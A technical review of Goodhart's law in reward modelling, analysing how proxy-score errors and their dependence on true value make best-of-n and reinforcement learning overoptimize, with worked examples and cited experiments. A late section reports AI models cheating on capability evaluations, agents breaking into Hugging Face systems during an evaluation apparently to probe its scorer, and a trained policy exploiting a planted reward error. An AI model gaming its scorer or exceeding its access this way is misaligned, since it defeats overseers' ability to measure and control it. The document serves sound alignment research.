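*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that when value and error are independent, accepting only scores above a threshold never lowers average value. The same is true of any method that multiplies an output's probability by a factor r(U) that rises with the score, including best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalized policy. Since r(U) averages 1 under the base policy, the change in average value is Cov(V, r(U)). With the error fixed at x, as in the threshold proof, r(v + x) rises with v, so the covariance can't be negative. Independence makes the average value the same at every x, so the overall covariance is the average of these fixed-error covariances and can't be negative either, regardless of the tails.

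The guarantee applies to selecting for higher scores, not to outputs with one particular score. If V is standard normal and the error is either 0 or 10 with equal chance, an output that scores 7 almost certainly has a true value of −3.

The theorems can reassure us that optimization does no harm in the worst case only if value and error are independent. One reader of the 2023 post objected to the word "catastrophic" because returning to the starting point isn't very bad, and a company could take the theorems as proof that optimization is harmless even in the worst case.

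One author also expected similar results to hold under much weaker assumptions. It is not enough to assume that errors are light-tailed at every true value, a candidate raised in the same discussion.

### An unbiased scorer that picks bad outputs

A scorer is *unbiased* if its errors average zero at every true value, meaning E[X | V = v] = 0 for all v. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to construct an unbiased scorer for which optimization does worse than picking at random.

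In a simple example, half of all outputs are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = −1. The scorer makes no errors on good outputs, so they all score exactly 1. On bad outputs its errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2, so any output that scores above 1 is bad. Score and value have a correlation of 0.58, and mild selection helps. The highest-scoring of three outputs has an average value of 0.41, compared with 0 for a random output. But the best of nine by score is slightly worse than random, the best of 16 averages −0.47, and the best of 100 is almost always bad.

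The error in this example is light-tailed, but the example also works with an error that has no tail. Suppose the error on bad outputs is either 3 or −3, with equal chance. Bad outputs then score 2 or −4 and good ones still score 1, so only bad outputs can get the highest possible score.

A designer who averaged the scores of outputs of known quality would find nothing wrong with the scorer. She needs to check instead whether the errors average zero at every *score*. If they do, then m(u) = u and selection works perfectly, whatever the tails. She can test this by grading high-scoring outputs, as long as their scores are as high as those she will later select for.

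### The window example of Kwa and colleagues

Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample in a footnote. True value V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. They state that E[V | U ≥ t] goes to 0 as t rises, so in the limit, selecting for high U does not raise expected V. An earlier version of this claim, in the comments on the 2023 post, begins with "I think".

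The limit appears to be 1. An output can reach a high score t in two ways. Its value can be t, with no error, which has a probability that falls roughly like exp(−t²/2). Or its value can lie in the window and its error can be large, which has a probability that falls roughly like exp(−t²/8). The second way is much more common when t is large, so nearly all outputs with extreme scores come from the window. Among those that score t, the density of true value is proportional to

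exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(t − v)²/8), which is proportional to exp(−5v²/8) · exp(tv/4).

As t grows, the factor exp(tv/4) increasingly favours larger values and pushes V to the top of the window. The window is symmetric around zero, but an output worth 1 needs less error than one worth −1 to reach the same score, and with normal errors that advantage grows with the score.

The table gives m(u) for the footnote's error and for an error that is normal with variance 4 on every output.

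| Score u | Error only in the window | Independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20.00 |

A gain that levels off at 1 is better than no gain, but the footnote still refutes the conjecture, because expected value does not grow without limit even though the errors are unbiased and light-tailed at every true value. Oddly, the scorer in the middle column also does worse at high scores, even though it makes no errors on the best outputs. If the window is moved to values between −2 and −1, the limit becomes −1, which is worse than random.

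Tails still matter inside the window. If the errors there follow a t distribution, a very high score is almost equally probable for every value between −1 and 1, so the posterior returns to the base distribution within the window and its mean goes to 0. The tail therefore determines which values are most common among the outputs with extreme scores, but the dependence determines which outputs get those scores.

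### Value that falls without limit

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage can be unlimited even when the scorer is unbiased. Its first five theorems assume that value and error are independent. In one of these cases, where value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the average value of the selected outputs first rises and then falls back to its level without optimization.

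Their Theorem 6 drops independence. It states that V and X can have a joint distribution with

Var(V) = 1, E[X | V = v] = 0 and Var(X | V = v) = ε² for every possible v,

for which the average value of the top-scoring share α of outputs goes to −∞ as α goes to zero. So neither a bias nor a larger variance on bad outputs is necessary.

In their construction, −V follows an exponential distribution, so values run from 0 downwards and average −1. The error density at true value v falls as a power of the error, with exponent

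4 + 1/(1 − v).

The error's tail exponent is 5 for the best outputs, 4.5 for an output worth −1, and close to 4 for very bad ones. A small probability of a negative error keeps the mean error at zero. Worse outputs have heavier-tailed errors, so they make up most of the outputs with high enough scores.

They take over extremely slowly. An output of value v has density e^v and a chance of a score above t that falls roughly like t^−(3 + 1/(1 − v)). Ignoring constants, the product is largest at

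v = 1 − √(log t).

For a threshold of a million, that is about −2.7. Reaching −14 would take a threshold near 10¹⁰⁰. The theorem proves that unlimited harm is possible under these restrictions, but this construction gives a designer no reason to expect much harm.

If the error variance can also depend on value, harm can come much sooner, even with light tails. Suppose value V is standard normal and the scorer makes no errors on outputs with positive value. On an output with a negative value v, its errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation |v|. Numerical integration gives an average value of 1.9 for outputs that score above 3 and −1.0 for those that score above 4. About one output in 7,000 scores above 4, so a designer could reach this reversal by ordinary sampling. The average is −3.4 for outputs that score above 9, and for a large threshold t it falls roughly like −√t.

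El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. They drew 100,000 random settings for how strongly the recommender adjusts to a user's feedback and computed total user satisfaction for each, once with the designers' estimate of addictiveness (the score) and once with the true figure (the value). Score and value had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest value, 56,539, had an identical score, but the setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a value of only 986. They don't consider this toy model compelling evidence about real systems, but it is an example of what the reviewer described, because the score is accurate at one setting and almost completely wrong at another.

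### The same tails with different dependence

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), by Majka and El-Mhamdi, classifies outcomes by what happens as the score threshold rises. In the *benign* case, score and value become uncorrelated among the selected outputs, but average value still approaches its maximum. In the *weak* case, average value stays below some level short of the maximum. In the *strong* case, it falls to the minimum. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any negative correlation between score and value among the top outputs, so their case of uniformly distributed value and power-law error is strong by that definition but only weak by the 2025 one.

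The first result of the 2025 paper gives the rate at which average value rises with the threshold when value and error are jointly normal with mean zero. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X and c for their covariance. If a > b, then for large t

E[V | U > t] ≈ t · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

while the correlation between score and value among the selected outputs goes to zero, which is the benign case. The paper concludes that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed.

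This conclusion is too general, because joint normality allows only one kind of dependence. Under it, the error can always be written as (c/a)V plus independent normal noise, so the score is a rescaled value plus independent noise. This means the error's spread cannot change with the value, although its average can. The unbiased scorers above are also light-tailed, and they do harm because the spread of their error changes with the value.

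For the paper's second result, V is exponential with mean 1, and the error given V = v has density

v · exp(−v((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) · (b − 1) · x^(b−2)/η^(b−1) for x > η,

where η is the smallest possible error and b now denotes a tail exponent. Over all outputs, the error follows a Pareto distribution, with P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1). Large errors go with small values, so this scorer is biased in favour of bad outputs. The paper proves that

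E[V | U > t] ≈ (η/t)^(b−1),

so average value falls to zero, the worst value possible.

Combining this example's two distributions in other ways changes the dependence between value and error but not the tails. Suppose η = 1, b = 4, and only scores above 100 are accepted. If value and error are independent, the selected outputs have an average value of 1.03, close to the base policy's 1. With the paper's dependence, the average is about 0.000001. If the largest errors instead fall on the most valuable outputs, in exact rank order, the average is 14.4. Someone who knew both tails exactly, but not how value and error were related, couldn't tell which of the three averages to expect.

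The paper also reports that, with this dependence, a *lighter* error tail makes value fall faster, since a larger b makes (η/t)^(b−1) shrink faster. This is true at a fixed threshold, but at high enough thresholds (η/t)^(b−1) is also the share of outputs that pass, so b makes no difference to a designer who selects a fixed share. For any b, the top millionth of outputs has an average value of about a millionth.

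### When the spread depends on the unknown

In these examples, changing the true value changes the shape of the error distribution as well as shifting the score. They are therefore not location models, and the conditions of Dawid and his successors don't apply as stated. The closest classical result is Andrade and O'Hagan's theorem about an unknown spread, in which the posterior still puts extra weight on larger spreads however extreme the observation is.

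Their example has four observations, 1, 2, 2 and 4, and a fifth that they move away from the others. The data follow a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and an unknown spread. They report that the posterior mean of the spread is 2.69 without the fifth observation. As the fifth observation grows, this posterior mean rises until the observation reaches about 45, then levels off at 4.76.

Taking logarithms turns a spread into a location, but Dawid's theorem still doesn't apply. Andrade and O'Hagan explain that the transformation doesn't preserve the tails. A density that falls as 1/y^(ρ+1) becomes one that falls as exp(−ρx) on the logarithmic scale. This exponential decay is the borderline case, where influence is bounded but doesn't fade.

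The same calculation works for proxy scores. Suppose that the error on an output of value v is σ(v) times a draw from a fixed distribution whose density falls as 1/x^(ρ+1). The probability density of a very high score u is then approximately proportional to σ(v)^ρ/u^(ρ+1). The factor that contains u is the same for every v and cancels. If very high values and very large spreads are rare enough, the distribution of true value at extreme scores converges to

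g(v) σ(v)^ρ / ∫ g(w) σ(w)^ρ dw,

and the gain over the base policy converges to

Cov(V, σ(V)^ρ) / E[σ(V)^ρ].

If σ is constant, the gain is zero and rejection is complete, as in the location theorems. Otherwise the designer learns from an extreme score only that the output is probably of a kind on which the scorer's errors vary widely. This raises the output's expected value if the errors are wider on good outputs, and lowers it if they are wider on bad ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives reasons for both. Ambitious plans may have larger effects and also be harder to evaluate, whereas some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, as formal proofs are. The second possibility makes the covariance negative, because if the scorer is accurate on the best outputs, the extreme scores come from the others.

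The exponent ρ also reverses the usual conclusion about tails: when errors have unequal spreads, heavier tails reduce the harm. Suppose outputs are again worth 1 or −1, and errors are twice as wide on the bad ones. With Cauchy errors (ρ = 1), bad outputs outnumber good ones by two to one at extreme scores, and the average value is −0.33. With t errors that have 3 degrees of freedom, the ratio is eight to one and the average is −0.78. With normal errors, the best case under independence, the share of bad outputs approaches 100% and the average approaches −1. Heavier tails reduce the harm because they make an extreme score less informative, including about the spread of the error behind it.

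## What experiments show about tails and about training

Researchers have been testing real reward models against these theories since 2022. The two most important questions are how often a reward model makes enormous errors, and whether a policy trained on its scores produces the same mix of outputs at each score as the base policy did.

### An early measurement of reward tails

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. (Their text once names Llama 7B-chat instead of Starling, but the plots show Starling's scores.) They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

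They judged the tails from probability plots and the Hill estimator. A probability plot compares the sorted scores with what a normal or exponential distribution would produce. The Hill estimator averages the logarithm of the ratio of each of the k highest scores to the (k+1)th highest. If the chance of a score above u falls as 1/u^a, the estimate settles near 1/a as k varies, but for a light-tailed distribution it doesn't settle.

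Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were more ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range, which would correspond to a tail falling as 1/u⁵. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the result for Llama's text because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens.

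A single Hill estimate is weak evidence for or against a heavy tail. For standard normal data, the estimator gives about 0.21 if it uses the top 5% of draws and 0.13 if it uses the top 1%. Adding 10 to every draw lowers the first figure to 0.035, which matters because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

Since random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text directly. Their algorithm used the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, over 1,000 rounds. The best text it found scored 2.2377, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70, or about −10 per token. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of

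0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

Kwa and colleagues give the gain in average reward as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but the expression as printed equals 0.019. They probably left out a minus sign, as they did in the KL formula beside it, because the stated result is correct if Llama's average reward was −0.3329. Either gain is tiny. If scores are normally distributed, accepting only the top one in 630,000 has the same KL divergence and raises the average by almost five standard deviations. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous scores at low KL divergence that their Theorem 1 requires, although it covered only a small part of the possible texts.

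### From the tail of the scores to the tail of the errors

These are measurements of the score U, whereas the theorems concern the error X. If value and error are independent, one can infer the second from the first. Choose c so that at least half of all outputs have a true value above −c. An output with such a value and an error above u + c scores above u, so

P(U > u) ≥ ½ · P(X > u + c).

A heavy upper tail in the error would therefore give the scores a heavy upper tail too, and light-tailed scores would rule it out.

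Without independence, the inference can fail. Suppose a few disastrous outputs have true values below −1,000, but the reward model scores each of them 1. Their errors exceed 1,000, yet none of the scores is extreme. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that value and error can both be heavy-tailed when the score isn't, but they consider this unusual. It seems more plausible for an agent that can delete a company's database than for a chat model that answers questions about baking.

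Samples can't establish how the far tail behaves. A model that scores texts of limited length can give only finitely many scores, so its scores have a maximum. The practical question is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range an optimizer will reach. If the base policy produces a certain kind of output once in 100,000 draws, there is an 85% chance that 16,000 samples will include none. A training run that scored a million outputs from the same policy would include about ten.

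Gui and colleagues prove that if two value curves differ only in the top share δ of scores, their best-of-n results can differ by at most n · δ times the range of true value. With 32 draws and a δ of one in 100,000, that limit is 0.03% of the range, so a designer who tests best-of-32 learns almost nothing about that part of the curve.

Their simulations show that a short test can mislead even when the errors are known to be heavy-tailed. With t errors that have between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, true value began to fall before n reached 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the base policy's average. With ν degrees of freedom, the remaining distance to that average shrinks like n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom and 0.81 for 30.

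### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

Problems with right and wrong answers allow a more direct measurement. All wrong answers to a problem have the same true value, so differences among their scores are differences in the reward model's errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used six recent reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model.

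For one of the language models, they report that extreme-value distributions, a family that includes both power-law and lighter tails, fit the scores reasonably well. More importantly for the theory, they also found that right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones. So the spread of the errors depends on the value, as it does for the unbiased scorers that pick bad outputs.

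Yano and colleagues work out the consequences for normal scores. If right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c, then best-of-n improves at first and later fails. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

When the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1, n* is about 7 if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. At 1.3 it is about 260, and at 1.1 it is about 5 × 10²¹, which no designer will reach. A modest difference in spread therefore determines whether the problem appears almost immediately or, in practice, never, even though all the tails are light.

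Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also report Hill estimates, for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each. The estimates vary widely between prompts, and some fall in what they call the heavy-tailed range. They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that the chance of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), where κ is their tail index. A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum, so a high estimate is not evidence of a heavy tail in the usual sense. With κ = 2, for example, about 10% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum.

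Because prompts vary, scores pooled across them could look heavy-tailed even if the scores for each prompt were normal. A mixture of normal distributions with different spreads can have much heavier tails than any one of them, as Student's t distribution does.

#### Light tails and harmful selection

To measure the harm directly, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. Answers in the top eighth of scores were correct more often than average in 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. For four of those six reward models, keeping the highest-scoring answer from a larger batch clearly reduced accuracy.

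| Reward model | Batch size with the highest accuracy | Accuracy lost by a batch of 32 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |

Starling-7B appears to be the model that Kwa and colleagues found to have light-tailed scores on Llama's text. If so, selecting programs by its scores still led to wrong ones, despite the light tails.

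Gui and colleagues also tested whether the spread of the top scores, without any grading, could predict where a limit on batch size would help. They used the AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen case where the limit helped above one where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The spread of top scores had an AUC of 0.355, with an interval that includes 0.5, while grading the top-scoring answers gave 0.983. The usual measure of a reward model, how often it ranks a right answer above a wrong one, gave 0.972. The limit helped in only nine of 130 cases, but the spread of top scores showed no sign of being useful.

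How often best-of-n fails seems to depend on the reward model and the batch size. Hsu and colleagues report that accuracy typically declines on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with batches of up to 1,024 and reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. Gui and colleagues, using 256 answers per problem, found no clear decline on two mathematics sets when they gave four reward models both the question and the answer. Best-of-n did fail with one of the four, Tulu-3 8B, when they gave that model only the answer. The best batch size fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy then dropped by 6 points. When they kept the normal chat format and masked the question, the clear decline disappeared. The missing question alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the changed format may have contributed.

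### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The classic comparison of the two methods is the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues. The "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they fitted the gold score with

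best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. They chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it made a real prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and therefore a later and higher peak.

According to these formulas, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at e times the peak distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence to reach the same scores. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods optimize.

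When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a somewhat lower gold score at low proxy scores but reached a higher peak. Thomas and Kwa took the similarity as a reason to assume, until someone shows otherwise, that training does about as well as conditioning.

That is a reasonable default, but equal average scores are a weak test of it. If the true value is standard normal and the errors follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the value curve m(u) is 0.46 at a score of 1, 1.00 at 3 and 0.41 at 10. A policy that always scores 3 then has an average value of 1.00. A policy that scores 1 on seven of every nine outputs and 10 on the other two also has an average score of 3, but its average value is 0.45. Both policies reweight the base policy by score alone. Gao and colleagues' curves could therefore differ even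 if training behaved exactly like conditioning, or match even if it didn't.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends their fits to methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement-learning formula again described how quality rose and then fell, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Overoptimization of this form evidently doesn't require a separate reward model.

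*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) updates the original design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It finds that performance grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) ),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no gain. At that point, doubling performance requires raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The same law fitted best-of-n and policy tilting, which usually means reweighting outputs by the exponential of their score. On that reading both methods are forms of conditioning, so their agreement is what the theory predicts, and tells us little about training by gradient steps.

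### Why light tails did not prevent overoptimization

Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores and believed that light-tailed, independent error prevents overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that error and value are dependent. In a footnote, they also allow that a better search might find heavy-tailed scores in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors.

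The proxy scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments count against the last explanation. Gao and colleagues report that these scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, this square root increases by a factor of 1.3 between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000. The expected highest of n normal draws also increases by a factor of 1.3, but for draws from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom it would increase by a factor of almost 4. This argument is approximate, because Gao and colleagues couldn't find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

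The conflict is also smaller than it looks. In the earlier example, the reward model is unreliable on 10% of outputs, and its errors are light-tailed and independent of value, yet best-of-100 does worse than best-of-10. So a decline from a peak doesn't prove that errors are heavy-tailed or that they depend on value. At least for best-of-n, it does prove that the value curve turns down, because Gui and colleagues show that a graph of true value against n can't have more turning points than the value curve.

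A fall below the base policy's average is more informative, because independent error cannot cause one under best-of-n. Three of the reward models in the table did worse on MBPP+ than picking an answer at random. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so this result also shows that no increasing transformation of the scores could make the errors independent of value. The main problem with these models is that their errors depend on value, whatever their tails are like. Gao and colleagues likewise expected their gold scores to decline mainly because of extremal Goodhart, as the policy moves away from the texts they had used to train the proxy.

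### A score-matched test

The theory suggests a more precise test of whether training behaves like conditioning. Reweighting by score alone doesn't change the distribution of true value at each score, so a designer can check whether training changes it.

For a single prompt, she draws many outputs from the base policy and many from the trained one, scores them all with the proxy and grades them by the true standard. She then weights each base output by r(u), the frequency of its score u under the trained policy divided by its frequency under the base policy. The weighted base sample now has the trained policy's score distribution, and its average value is what conditioning would have achieved. The difference is

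E_trained[V] − E_base[r(U) · V] = ∫ (m_trained(u) − m(u)) q_trained(u) du,

where m_trained is the trained policy's own value curve and q_trained is its density of scores. A negative result means that training found worse outputs than the base policy produces at the same scores, and a positive result means that it found better ones. It is safer to compare the two within narrow bands of score as well, since a gain in one band could hide a loss in another.

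In the earlier example of a policy that learns only to flatter, base outputs have an average value of 0.9. Reweighting them to match the trained policy's scores raises the average value to 9, but the policy's actual average value is 0. The test thus splits the change of −0.9 into a gain of 8.1 from higher scores and a loss of 9 from how the policy achieves them.

The main limit is that base samples may never reach the trained policy's scores. If both policies have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and training has raised the average by s standard deviations, the weights become so uneven that N base samples are equivalent to only about N · e^(−s²) equally weighted ones. With 10,000 samples per prompt, as in Yano and colleagues' data, a rise of 2 standard deviations leaves the equivalent of about 180 samples, and a rise of 3 leaves about one. The test therefore works well for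 mild optimization, which is the least worrying case.

Comparing successive checkpoints of the same training run is a partial remedy. If each step raises scores by 1 standard deviation, the effective sample size is 37% of the original, and a designer can test whether each checkpoint is a score-only reweighting of the previous one. If every step passes, so does the whole run, but small differences could accumulate unnoticed, and the designer would have to grade outputs from every checkpoint.

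The grading also has to be accurate. Gao and colleagues could get unlimited gold scores only because their gold standard was another model, with the same architecture as the proxies. They warn that errors shared between reward models might make their setting differ from the real one. If the grader and the proxy both give confident prose too high a score, the test won't detect a policy that learns to write it.

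### Policies that find the scorer's errors

Training can lead a policy to outputs with enormous errors if those outputs are easy to reach. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B by reinforcement learning on a proxy score. They used a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat more than normal. Later, its answers consisted largely of that word, and the proxy score passed a billion.

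This weakens the reply that training may never find such outputs, since the policy could reach them gradually by adding one "the" at a time. But Kwa and colleagues introduced the error themselves, and they note that limiting the range of rewards would have prevented the result. The experiment is evidence about what training can find, but not about how often real reward models contain such errors.

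Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover policies that deliberately manipulate a scorer, because their models weren't capable of it. They warned that their trends might break down once models were. Models' behavior in 2026 evaluations has come closer to such manipulation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete on half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated.

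In August 2026 METR reported on a group of OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Neither report compares a trained policy with its base model at equal scores. If the base model cheated in the same proportion of its high-scoring attempts as the trained policy, conditioning would still describe what training did. Checking this would require enough high-scoring attempts from the base model, but it may almost never succeed at tasks that take a person days, even by cheating.

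## Whether the statistician's remedies work under optimization

A statistician who distrusts an extreme observation can pull her estimate towards the prior, check whether her model could have produced such an observation, or take more measurements. A designer can do the same with proxy scores, if these methods still work when a search produced the extreme score.

### Ranking by expected value

Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) considers a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the winner's estimate tends to be too high. In one of their examples, reproduced in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three projects are all worth zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, so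 the manager should expect the chosen project to fall short by that much. With ten projects the average is 1.54.

If the projects differ in value, the disappointment shrinks, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best project 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed.

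Ben-Haim compares the highest-scoring option with the truly best one to prove that the disappointment can't be negative on average. The highest-scoring option has at least as high a score as the best option and no higher a value, so its score exceeds its value by at least as much. For the best option, this excess averages zero because its estimate is unbiased and nobody chose it for its score. The proof requires no assumption about tails or about how errors on different options are related.

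Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by posterior mean. As in Dawid's argument about selection, the posterior mean already accounts for all the scores, so if the prior is right, the winner's true value will on average equal its posterior mean. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the winner scored 2.5, but its expected value would be 1.25.

If the value curve m(u) always rises, the correction improves the designer's forecast but doesn't change which answer she picks, because ranking answers by m(u) puts them in the same order as ranking them by u. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, likewise describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate that doesn't imply a bad decision.

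The correction changes the choice when the value curve turns down. In the earlier example of a reward model that is unreliable on 10% of outputs, the curve peaks at a score of about 3, and the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an expected true value of 0.45. If the designer instead picks the output with the highest m(u), she usually gets one that scores close to 3, and the expected value rises to about 1.22. A larger batch would add almost nothing, because her choice is already near the top of the curve.

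The statistician could do better if she knew which outputs the reward model was unreliable on. She could then estimate value separately for each kind of output. Both estimates would rise with the score, but a score of 3 would imply a value of 1.5 for a reliably scored output and 0.12 for an unreliably scored one. Choosing the output with the highest posterior mean out of 100 would give an expected value of about 1.75. Smith and Winkler's analysis also covers options with different levels of uncertainty, where the correction can change the ranking even though each option's estimated value still rises with its score.

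A developer could go further and train a policy on m(U) instead of U. If the curve has a peak, the policy no longer gains by pushing scores beyond it. But m(u) describes the base policy's outputs. In the earlier example, where 90% of the outputs that score 10 are excellent and the rest only flatter the reader, m(10) is 9. A policy that learns only to flatter would earn a corrected score of 9 every time, though its true value would be 0.

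### Whether honest uncertainty is enough

Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019) makes the most optimistic case for the Bayesian remedy. He imagines a robot crossing a room to reach a goal. Its designers penalize it for running over a baby, so it avoids the baby but crushes the vases, which they forgot to mention. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as an example of the things people value. From a few labelled objects, it might estimate that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby, and choose a route that crushes fewer unknown objects.

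The designers may be overconfident too. In Armstrong's example, they first estimate that one object in twelve matters, then one in nine, then one in six, though in hindsight they would say one in three. The robot can notice that the revisions always go the same way and move straight to one in three. Armstrong concludes that if designers account for all their uncertainty like this, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

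In a second post, *All I know is Goodhart*, he considers an agent that knows the proxy score of every policy but little else, and that treats any pattern of errors as exactly as probable as its mirror image. The errors cancel in expectation, so the agent maximizes the proxy. In the terms used here, the agent believes that errors average zero at every score, so m(u) equals u. If that belief is right, it should maximize the proxy. Uncertainty about the errors therefore protects the designer only if it is asymmetric in the right direction.

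Armstrong then adds the fact that the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true value than some default policy. This rules out at least half of the possible error patterns and makes the highest-scoring policy look worse. A commenter objects that the agent may just switch to a very different policy that scores almost as high, and that the added fact gives no information about that policy. The objection seems right to the extent that errors on different policies are unrelated.

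In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a reply to Armstrong, Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, in which high scores are partly luck. Part of his argument concerns *calibration*. Estimates are calibrated if nobody could improve them with a rule that looks only at the estimate, such as "take a tenth off anything above 5". Posterior means are calibrated if the prior is correct. If the prior is wrong, a Bayesian may repeatedly see her estimates come out too high and never fully correct them. Demski thinks methods that learn to be calibrated handle regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian updating does, but they can't help with extreme scores that have rarely or never come up.

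He also points out that Bayesian guarantees usually require *realizability*, meaning that at least one hypothesis in the prior is true. An agent with limited memory can't list every way a score might go wrong. In the first comment below his post, someone who appears to be Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary and proposes defining human preferences as the output of a construction process, so that they are in the set of hypotheses by definition.

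Even a prior that includes the truth may not be enough. Suppose an agent has three candidate definitions of true value and gives the correct one a weight of 40% and the others 30% each. One plan is worth 5 under all three. Another is worth 0 under the correct definition and 10 under the other two, so its expected value is 6 and the agent chooses it. Demski first estimates that the correct definition needs a weight above one half to be sure of getting any consideration. The commenter replies that this depends on value being roughly linear in resources, and that the loss would be limited if true value fell steeply whenever something important ran out. Demski accepts that extra assumptions could help but doubts that uncertainty alone leads an agent to satisfy several definitions at once.

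*AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, agrees with Armstrong that maximizing expected value is always optimal for an agent with the right beliefs. It also agrees with Demski that the optimizer's curse remains a problem in practice. A real agent can only estimate the curve that gives the expected value at each score, so it maximizes a proxy for the corrected score, and the curse applies to that proxy too. The curve can be complicated. In one of the group's examples, where errors cluster tightly around −1, 0 and 1 and true values are uniform, expected value rises and falls several times as the score increases. An agent that assumed a single cluster of errors would miss most of these changes.

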